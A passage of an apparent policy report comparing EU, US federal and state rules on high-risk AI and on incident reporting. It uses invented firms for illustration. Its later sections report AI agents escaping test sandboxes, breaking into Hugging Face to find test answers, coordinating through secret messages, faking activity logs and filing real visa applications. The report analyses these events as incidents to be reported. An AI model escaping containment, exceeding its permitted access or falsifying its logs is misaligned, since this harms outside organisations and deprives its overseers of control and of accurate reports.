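The rules apply to systems already on sale by then only if their design changes significantly. If Marlow sells its first copy of Shortlist in November 2027 and does not change the design, it can keep selling it to private employers without ever meeting Articles 9, 10 and 15. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The exemption may matter less for AI than for lifts, because software companies rarely leave a product unchanged for long. But it gives Marlow a reason to argue that replacing Wren with a newer model is not a significant change.

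### High-impact AI in the US government

American federal agencies follow memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their spending and management. OMB's March 2024 memo, M-24-10, defined two categories of AI. "Safety-impacting" AI could significantly affect things such as human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. "Rights-impacting" AI was a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on a person's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to government services.

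In April 2025, memo M-25-21 replaced both with "high-impact AI". The new term covers AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. It doesn't apply to national security systems.

The words "principal basis" make the federal term narrower than the EU's. If recruiters at an agency treated Shortlist's score as one of five equal considerations, the agency could argue that the score was not a principal basis for any decision. In the EU, the tool would still be high-risk. The memo limits this argument by presuming that certain uses, including screening job applicants, are high-impact. An agency can overturn the presumption for a particular system but has to document why.

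An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, in a way that reflects what is likely to happen in practice. An agency that buys its AI often cannot see the model or data. The memo suggests that it send the system queries and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results. An agency planning to use Shortlist could assemble 500 old applications, have experienced staff rate them without seeing Shortlist's scores, and compare the ratings with the scores.

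The agency must also complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, expected benefits, data quality, costs, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and an official accepts the remaining risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it, and give people a way to appeal.

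The 2024 memo separately required agencies to assess rights-impacting AI for unfair effects on different groups and to reduce discrimination. The 2025 memo dropped this requirement. The impact assessment still has a civil rights heading, but an agency could now report that Shortlist agrees with its staff 90% of the time without breaking the figure down by race or sex.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical work. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Small, time-limited pilots can also go ahead without all the safeguards.

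Agencies' yearly AI inventories show how these labels work in practice. The combined inventory of December 2024, the last under the old terms, listed more than 1,700 uses. Agencies had labelled 227 of them, about one in eight, as safety- or rights-impacting. They asked for more time to comply for 206 of those, about nine in ten, and OMB granted extensions of up to a year. An extension only postpones the safeguards, whereas a waiver removes one, but the number of extensions suggests that agencies were far from ready. Before those extensions ran out, OMB replaced the memo and set a new deadline of April 2026.

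### Colorado drops "high-risk"

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in 2024, but it never took effect. It covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about someone, such as whether to give them a job or a loan. The law would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and users and required annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. President Trump's December 2025 order cited the law as its example of a harmful state rule.

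A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's AI Act on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, weeks before the act was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

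The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. It does not use the term "high-risk". The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. A score that counted for a fifth of a hiring decision could meet this test, even if it would not be a principal basis under the federal memo. But Colorado excludes tools that only summarise information for a person to review. It also excludes advertising, whereas the EU covers targeted job advertisements.

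The greater change is in the duties that follow from the definition. A developer must tell its customers about the product's intended uses, the kinds of data used to train it and its "known" limitations. An employer must notify applicants that it uses the technology. If it rejects someone, it must explain the technology's role within 30 days and, if the applicant asks, provide human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Neither the developer nor the employer has to test the product, so a developer that has never checked its tool for bias may have no known bias to disclose.

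Under the law, developers and employers still have some reason to test, because existing bans on discrimination apply. If an applicant sues successfully, the court divides the fault between the developer and the employer, and neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination. Evidence of careful testing would help either of them in court. But if either found bias and didn't correct it, the test results would help the applicant, so a cautious lawyer might advise against testing for bias.

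### Who tests a hiring tool built on a frontier model

The three sets of rules differ on who has the main job of testing Shortlist. In the EU it is Marlow, which makes the tool, and in the US government it is the agency that uses it, while Colorado gives the job to no one. The table shows how the EU's duties will be divided from December 2027 if the customer is a private employer.

| What needs testing | Larkfield, maker of Wren | Marlow, maker of Shortlist | Employer |
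|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | must test | no duty | no duty |
| Accuracy and bias of Shortlist's scores | must agree to supply information and access | must test | must monitor the tool in use |
| Bias among this employer's own applicants | no duty | no specific duty | no duty to test in advance |
| Whether many tools built on Wren reject the same people | only if it judges the risk systemic | no duty | no duty |

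Larkfield could run general bias tests on Wren, but these would be a poor substitute for Marlow's own tests. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that scores on general benchmarks are often only weakly connected to performance on a particular task. A traditional hiring program has one job, so testers can hold back some past cases and see whether it predicts them. Wren can do thousands of jobs, and its behaviour depends on the instructions each customer writes. If Marlow tells Wren to reward "steady careers", Wren may mark down women who took time off to raise children, and no test of Wren alone would find this. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that governments regulate uses and their effects instead of a model's technical features.

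Marlow has the opposite difficulty, since it knows the use but not the model. Article 10 requires it to examine its data, but if Marlow only writes instructions for Wren, it may have no training data. The legal text doesn't make clear whether Marlow is responsible for the vast amount of text Larkfield used to train Wren. In practice, Marlow couldn't inspect that text, so it can only test Wren's outputs.

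Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, Larkfield and Marlow must set out in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance that Marlow needs to comply. A company that ignores this duty can be fined. Larkfield might have to disclose, for example, that Wren's answers become less reliable in Hungarian, but the agreement does not oblige it to run new tests on hiring.

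The employer has the best evidence of how a hiring tool treats its applicants, but it has the fewest duties to check. A tool that treats applicants for office jobs in Amsterdam fairly may not do so for warehouse jobs in Rotterdam, where more applicants learned their trade abroad. A private employer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool and watch for problems, but it doesn't have to test the tool on its own applicants before relying on it. Public employers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. A US agency has to run its own test, though not necessarily one for bias.

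The last row of the table describes a harm that no single customer could see. Suppose forty companies build hiring tools on Wren, and Wren consistently scores people who trained in the army too low. Each tool might pass its maker's tests, because former soldiers are a small share of any one set of CVs. But a former soldier who applies to thirty employers could be rejected by all of them for the same reason. Only Larkfield can look for this pattern across all the tools, and it has to look only if it decides the risk is systemic.

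An employer may also use a general chatbot instead of buying a hiring tool. If a manager pastes fifty CVs into Wren's ordinary chat window and asks for the best five, Larkfield can say that it never intended Wren for hiring. In the EU, the manager's firm may then become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the testing duties that Marlow would have had. If Larkfield has clearly specified that its chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system, it does not have to give the firm documents or technical access. A firm with six employees is unlikely to know these rules or run the tests.

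In Colorado, the answer depends on who counts as a "person." The state's law exempts general chat tools whose terms of use forbid consequential decisions, provided that no "person" intends the tool for such a decision. If the manager can be that person, the law applies and the applicants should receive notice. If the word covers only the companies that make and sell the chatbot, the firm may owe the applicants nothing under this law. Larkfield is better protected in either case. A company that supplies a component for someone else's hiring tool is not a "developer" if it has no actual knowledge of that use, so Larkfield has little reason to ask its customers what they are building.

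## Critical safety incidents and the Hugging Face breach

The frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois also require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and all three define the term in the same words. The definition had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach.

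### What developers must report, and to whom

The wording summarised by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) makes any of these a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes to or copying of them, if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result
- harm that occurs because a catastrophic risk has become reality
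- a developer's loss of control over a frontier model, if this kills or physically injures someone
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

The bodily injury requirement produces some odd results. If a thief copied Wren's weights from Larkfield, the invented developer, and used them to steal $900 million without hurting anyone, the theft would not be a critical safety incident. But if Larkfield lost control of Wren in a warehouse and a robot Wren was steering broke a worker's arm, Larkfield would have to report it.

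The duty to report critical safety incidents under California's SB 53 covers every developer of a frontier model, including those with revenue of $500 million or less, which have few other obligations under the law. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. From the start of 2027, the New York and Illinois laws will allow 72 hours to report an incident, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

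The report can be very short, since the law requires only four items, including the date and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, according to the statutory text published by the legal database Counsel Stack.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers send and may review those from the public. The office or the attorney general can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after considering any risk to trade secrets or security. Even the versions lawmakers see may be redacted where companies claim a trade secret (CalMatters, 2025). The public will see only the yearly anonymised summary.

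The reporting section doesn't mention the victim. If Wren broke into a hospital's network, Larkfield could comply with that section without contacting the hospital, though another law might require it to.

### How late amendments narrowed the definition

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required reports in many more cases. The table compares the July 2025 wording, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded it, with the law Governor Newsom signed two months later.

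| Event | July 2025 draft | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies weights without permission | reportable | reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | reportable | reportable, though fewer risks count as catastrophic |
| The developer loses control of a model | reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | reportable only if it causes death or injury |
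| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | reportable unless a test was designed to elicit it | must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the change as limiting certain categories "to those that actually result in harm". This is true of stolen weights, which now count only if harm results. Loss of control already required harm, but the amendments stopped counting harm to money or property. Deception is now the only event a developer might have to report before anyone is hurt, and the amendments added a condition that is difficult to meet.

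There was a reasonable case for narrowing the July wording on weights somewhat, since read literally it would have covered an engineer who opened a restricted folder by mistake and closed it again. But drafters could have excluded trivial access and still required a report when a foreign intelligence service copies a model. A warning is most useful right after the theft, when police can look for the thief and other developers can check their own servers. By the time someone is injured, the thief may have had the model for a year.

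The amended definition also fits poorly with the statute's stated purpose, because requiring reports only after an injury will often leave emerging risks unreported. According to the law's opening findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), timely reporting is essential so that authorities are "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks".

### What happened at Hugging Face

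On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible were its own. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks so that the results would be accurate, and had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The models got out, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. OpenAI had told them to hack, but apparently nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack a real company. Hugging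 Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation with more details. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

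OpenAI voluntarily gave these investigators access and set the limits of their work. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards or its response had worked. The fullest public account of the breach therefore doesn't establish what OpenAI knew and when, which is probably among the first things a regulator would ask.

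OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office, though LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that it was uncertain whether OpenAI had to.

### Applying the definition to the breach

Arnold and Llerena compared the breach with each part of the state definition. The weights category would not apply even if someone had copied OpenAI's weights, because nobody was injured. The cost to Hugging Face was far below the level of a catastrophe. The enacted wording covers "loss of control" only when it causes death or bodily injury, although the phrase naturally describes what happened. The remaining category, deception, requires a developer to report only if three conditions are all met.

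One legal requirement is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible but unclear. The agents had tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, but they might simply have used every means available, and outsiders didn't yet know whether they had hidden what they were doing. The faked logs that investigators described in August make the case for deception much stronger. A false log misleads whoever is monitoring the agent, and a court could recognise that without deciding whether an AI system can "intend" to deceive.

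The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better. If Larkfield tests whether Wren will lie to Larkfield's monitoring software, and Wren does, the exception keeps that lie from counting as an incident. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking within a closed environment, not deception of OpenAI itself.

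The last condition, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet, is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Better hacking ability makes an agent's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements to a model. A breach with limited financial harm and no injuries is far less severe than an event that kills more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion in property.

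The breach arguably did show an increased catastrophic risk. California's list of catastrophic dangers includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both without being asked. A developer that sees this learns something about the chance of a much larger attack. But the statute sets no baseline for "increased". OpenAI could compare the risk with that of its previous model, or with its own estimate the day before the breach. It could also argue that testing a model without its usual filters is little evidence about the version customers use, although the catastrophic-risk definition also covers internal use.

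If a company's lawyers thought each of the three conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, they would put the chance that all three were met at about one in three. It is also unclear whether the law covered the internal model mainly responsible for the breach, because, according to LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI), public information doesn't establish whether that model passed 10^26 operations. If it didn't, only GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the breach could count.

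A company may also have to investigate before it knows whether its model deceived it or has become more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting is meant to produce this information, so it makes little sense to require it before a report is due.

### California's response

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

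This is reasonable as a general statement about the law. If criminals tricked an OpenAI accountant into revealing a password and stole payroll records, California would have no reason to treat the theft as an AI safety incident. The Hugging Face breach was different because OpenAI's own models carried out the attack. The office's view is not a court ruling, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

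The result would probably have been different under the July 2025 draft. OpenAI lost control of its models, which alone would have been enough to require a report if Hugging Face's costs counted as damage to its rights in money or property. The faked logs would have been a second reason to report, with no need to estimate catastrophic risk. The draft also covered all of a large developer's foundation models, so the amount of computation used for the internal model wouldn't have mattered. Senator Scott Wiener believes his vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered the breach.

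Even if the breach had been reportable, the state might have learned very little from the report. OpenAI could have met the requirements with a date, a sentence on deception, a note that it was using the models internally, and a statement that the models had "left a test environment and entered another company's systems". Arnold and Llerena list other facts officials would have needed, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how strongly the test had pushed the models towards a solution, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

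Confidentiality makes it hard to check whether developers are following the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If California has received no reports, that could mean no incident has met the definition or a company has failed to report one. The yearly summary will at least show whether the office has reviewed any incidents.

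### Similar incidents at other companies

Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic eventually described four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

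In May, OpenAI's agents also flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, an agent breached an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It has since apologised. If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, a month would have been twice as long as California allows for reporting it, and ten times as long as New York and Illinois will allow.

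*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a stranger case, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

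Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition. The public has learned about these incidents largely from voluntary disclosures, the victims, journalists and outside researchers. According to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment in September and revealed six more incidents. The framework is an attempt to make the company's disclosures more regular. It is useful while OpenAI wants to follow it, but it is voluntary and doesn't bind competitors.

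The federal government has also begun to ask for incident reports. After Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report a breakout.

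A federal reporting process could eventually replace California's in practice. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then comply with California's standard by following the federal one, even if the federal one didn't require a report to California.

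Some experts think these incidents reveal more about careless testing than about dangerous models. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes them to faulty test environments and argues that following cybersecurity standards that are several years old could have prevented them. This explanation fits Anthropic's misconfigured tests well, but it fits less well for OpenAI's agents, which found their own way out and falsified their logs, although a stronger sandbox might have held them. Thallam still suggests that Congress could create an incident-reporting system. Regulators would want to know if a laboratory repeatedly leaves its test environments open, whether or not its models deceive anyone.

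### Proposals to change the definition

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

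The legislative session was nearly over, and the definition stayed as it was. On 18 September, California Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the AI safety laws. These were to include a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large developers had recently reported. Newsom also asked about placing independent verifiers inside laboratories and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. The legislature still has to pass any new definition, because an executive order cannot change a statute.

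LawAI responded with detailed amendments. It would make four kinds of event reportable whether or not harm follows:

- unauthorised access to, or changes to or copying of, unreleased weights
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to or disruption of critical infrastructure

It would also lower the threshold for harm. Developers would have to report a single death or serious injury, or substantial property damage, if a model materially contributed to it through one of the law's catastrophic dangers or through automated AI research. Developers of frontier models would also have to report incidents involving their smaller models, because LawAI expects models trained with less than 10^26 operations to surpass today's frontier models soon. They would also report near misses and other events they considered important for public safety,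 public health or national security.

The table applies each version to four cases. It assumes that under OpenAI's proposal developers would have to report what their monitoring found.

| Case | Current law | July 2025 draft | OpenAI's proposal | LawAI's amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face breach | probably not | probably | yes | yes |
| A spy copies unreleased weights and nobody is hurt | no | yes | no | yes |
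| A model leaves its sandbox and posts on a public website | only if it deceives its developer and shows increased catastrophic risk | only if it deceives its developer | probably not | yes |
| A model files real visa applications by mistake | no | probably not | probably not | if it got around a control, or the developer thinks it important |

The posting case is based on a real incident. The day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI's proposal covers the breach but would probably leave out this earlier sign of the same problem, because the model did not take anyone's confidential information.

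LawAI also wants the Office of Emergency Services to be able to demand records and testimony, examine the systems involved in an incident with the help of outside experts, and publish findings. Developers would have to keep evidence for five years. The office could also send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness, which current law doesn't authorise.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, makes similar recommendations and also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to the company running it. In July, Hugging Face knew that an agent had attacked it before anyone had publicly connected the agent to OpenAI. If nobody had made the connection, no reporting duty could have helped, because a developer can report only what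 it knows.

On 18 November, the Governor of California published the recommendations that the September order had requested. The announcement includes a call for expanded incident reporting but no new definition, so it is still up to legislators to settle the difference between OpenAI's wording and LawAI's.

### Reporting events before they cause harm

The main choice for legislators is whether to require developers to report certain events as soon as they happen or only after someone is hurt. LawAI prefers to base reporting on events that a developer can observe, such as a model entering another company's server. An engineer can usually confirm this from logs, whereas estimating whether it "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe is largely guesswork. Clearer wording would protect developers as well as the public, because the attorney general would be less likely to disagree later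 with a company that had followed it.

Even observable events need some interpretation. In the visa case, Anthropic's model may have got around a restriction, or it may have been allowed to use the internet and picked the wrong website. Under LawAI's wording, Anthropic would have to decide whether the model had circumvented a control. That is easier than judging how likely a future disaster has become, because it concerns something that has already happened.

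A broader definition would produce more reports, possibly far too many. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every such attempt were reportable, a small state office could spend its time reading about attempts to cheat on tests. For this reason, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised starting with a narrow list and widening it as reports came in. But the list was so narrow that the public learned of the incident that exposed its gaps only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

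The number of reports depends heavily on how legislators define a reportable incident. Suppose Larkfield runs Wren through 50,000 tests in a month. In 400 of them, Wren tries to do something forbidden, and Larkfield's controls stop it. In six, Wren gets past a control but stays inside Larkfield's network. In one, it enters another company's server and reads a confidential file. Nobody is hurt, and Wren hides nothing from Larkfield.

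Under the present law, Larkfield would report none of these. OpenAI's proposal would probably require one report. LawAI's would probably require seven, plus any stopped attempts that Larkfield considered important. A rule covering every near miss would require 407. An official could read seven reports carefully but would probably miss the most important one among 407.

The state doesn't need the same kind of report for every event. Larkfield could report the intrusion into another company within days, describe the six internal escapes briefly, and give only a total for the 400 stopped attempts in a quarterly report. If that total rose to 2,000 the next quarter, officials would have a reason to ask questions. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar system of short notices while a company is still handling an emergency, fuller reports afterwards, and periodic or aggregated reports for less urgent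 events. They would keep the heavier demands for the most serious incidents.

Other industries already collect reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that experts had not agreed on how to define an incident for AI. It examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses how mandatory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels. California has a small voluntary channel, because SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the 10^26 threshold. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that early choices, including how to sort incident information, will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

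Cost is a more serious objection to monitoring than to the reports. Someone at Larkfield could fill in the four required items in an afternoon, but watching thousands of agents during training takes engineers and computing power. OpenAI said that its tighter safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, argued that OpenAI's proposal could create a "moat" protecting established firms from competitors that cannot afford such systems, though he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

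At present this would affect few small companies, because hardly any can afford to train a model above 10^26 operations. The objection will matter more if training becomes cheaper and the threshold stays the same. Legislators could then require only large frontier developers to do full monitoring and ask smaller ones to report the incidents they find.

A wider duty to report could also discourage developers from looking for incidents, so LawAI proposes requiring them to maintain reasonable detection procedures. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" protections to encourage early and candid reports. These protections should have limits, since it makes much more sense to shield a company that promptly reports a mistake than one that ignored warnings for months.

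On balance, the case for requiring reports before any harm occurs is strongest for stolen weights and intrusions into other organisations' systems, because these events are serious and a developer can usually recognise them without predicting the future. The case is weaker for attempts that a developer's controls stopped, because officials would probably learn more from a regular count of these than from hundreds of separate reports.

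California may soon decide whether to change its definition. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect the same month with the old definition. If only California changes its wording, a developer may have to report a breakout to California but not to New York or Illinois.

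## Serious incidents in the EU AI Act

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to one regulator, the EU's AI Office. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report any "serious incident". Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this breach, but that companies may not have to report similar ones in future. Whether they must depends largely on whether the law covers a model before its release.

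### Four kinds of harm

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU-law obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights"
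- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU AI Act, an AI incident is serious if it leads to even one death, directly or indirectly. The definition could therefore cover a chatbot whose medical advice leads to a patient's death. It could also cover a hiring tool that unlawfully rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin.

The infrastructure category covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible. Suppose Wren, the model made by the invented company Larkfield, cut off a city's electricity for six hours. If engineers fully restored the supply and nobody was seriously harmed, Larkfield could argue that it had nothing to report. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion.

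In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents under Article 73, which sets the reporting duty for high-risk systems such as hiring tools. The draft expressly excludes the duty for models in Article 55. Larkfield could use the draft to interpret the words that the two duties share, but couldn't be sure that the AI Office would read them the same way.

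### A definition for systems and a duty for models

Under the Act, Wren is a model, and a chatbot or hiring program that contains it is a system. Article 55 requires the provider of a model to record what it learns about serious incidents and possible remedies, and to report this "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the definition of a serious incident mentions only systems.

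Suppose Shortlist, the hiring tool that Marlow builds on Wren, starts rejecting everyone with a foreign surname. The malfunctioning system is Marlow's, even if the cause is a flaw in Wren. A literal reading leaves it unclear whether Larkfield has had a serious incident.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the four kinds of harm to any incident or malfunction of a model. They also add "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which are not in Article 3(49). These breaches include cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights, whether by a thief or by the model itself. If a spy stole Wren's weights and nobody was hurt, Larkfield would have to report the theft under the Commission's reading, but not under California's law.

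The Code of Practice makes the same addition in Measure 9.3, which lists reporting deadlines. Neither text settles what the law means. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, so a company that ignores them takes a risk.

The Code is voluntary, and under its glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. If the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach without any of the four harms was not a serious incident, a company that had signed the Code could argue that it no longer had to report such breaches. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

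### When a report is due and what it contains

The Act requires reports "without undue delay" and gives no number of days. The Code, in the copy published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets these deadlines, except in exceptional circumstances:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
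| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The shorter deadlines for infrastructure and cybersecurity make sense if the purpose is to stop an attack that may still be spreading. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the harm.

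The initial report must identify the victims and the model, set out the chain of events, and describe what the company has done or plans to do, along with anything it thinks the authorities should do. The company updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final version within 60 days after that. The final version includes a root cause analysis that covers the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed. California requires four items, which would give an official much less information.

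Meta did not sign the Code, so its only deadline for reporting a serious incident is the Act's "without undue delay". If one of its models hacked into a bank's systems, Meta could argue that it was reasonable to investigate for three weeks before reporting it.

### Applying the definition to Hugging Face

According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), OpenAI's agents took control of a server at Hugging Face, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Nobody was hurt, and even if Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure, the disruption was hardly irreversible.

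The fundamental-rights category might apply if the agents reached personal data. HSF Kramer says that British and EU data-protection law requires organisations to report a personal data breach even when no human carried out the attack. But that duty is separate from reporting under the AI Act, and a successful hack does not prove that anyone infringed data-protection law. OpenAI would need to know what data the agents saw and who, if anyone, had broken their obligations.

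It is also uncertain whether the breach did "serious harm to property". The Act doesn't say whether property has to be physical. If an agent wiped a company's only copy of a valuable database, most people would probably say it had damaged the company's property. If the agent only copied the database, the company might lose just as much money, but a lawyer could argue that nothing had been damaged.

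According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft guidance on high-risk systems lists factors for judging the seriousness of harm to property, including the economic impact, the property's cultural significance and the permanence of the damage. Economic impact could include the cost of rebuilding servers. The other two factors seem to fit a damaged painting better than stolen passwords, which a company can change.

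An entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), does call the breach "a direct harm to property". An AI system generated the entry's explanation, so it is weak evidence of what the OECD thinks. Still, the Commission's draft guidance says reporting under the Act should align with the OECD's framework where possible.

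The breach fits the Commission's extra category much better, provided that the category includes attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. That is the better reading of both the Commission's text and the Code. The Commission links the category to the provider's duty to mitigate systemic risks, which include large cyberattacks by a model, as well as to its duty to secure the model. Its wording, "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", could still describe only the theft or sabotage of OpenAI's own technology. The Code is clearer, because its five-day deadline applies when the involvement of a company's model "led to" a breach.

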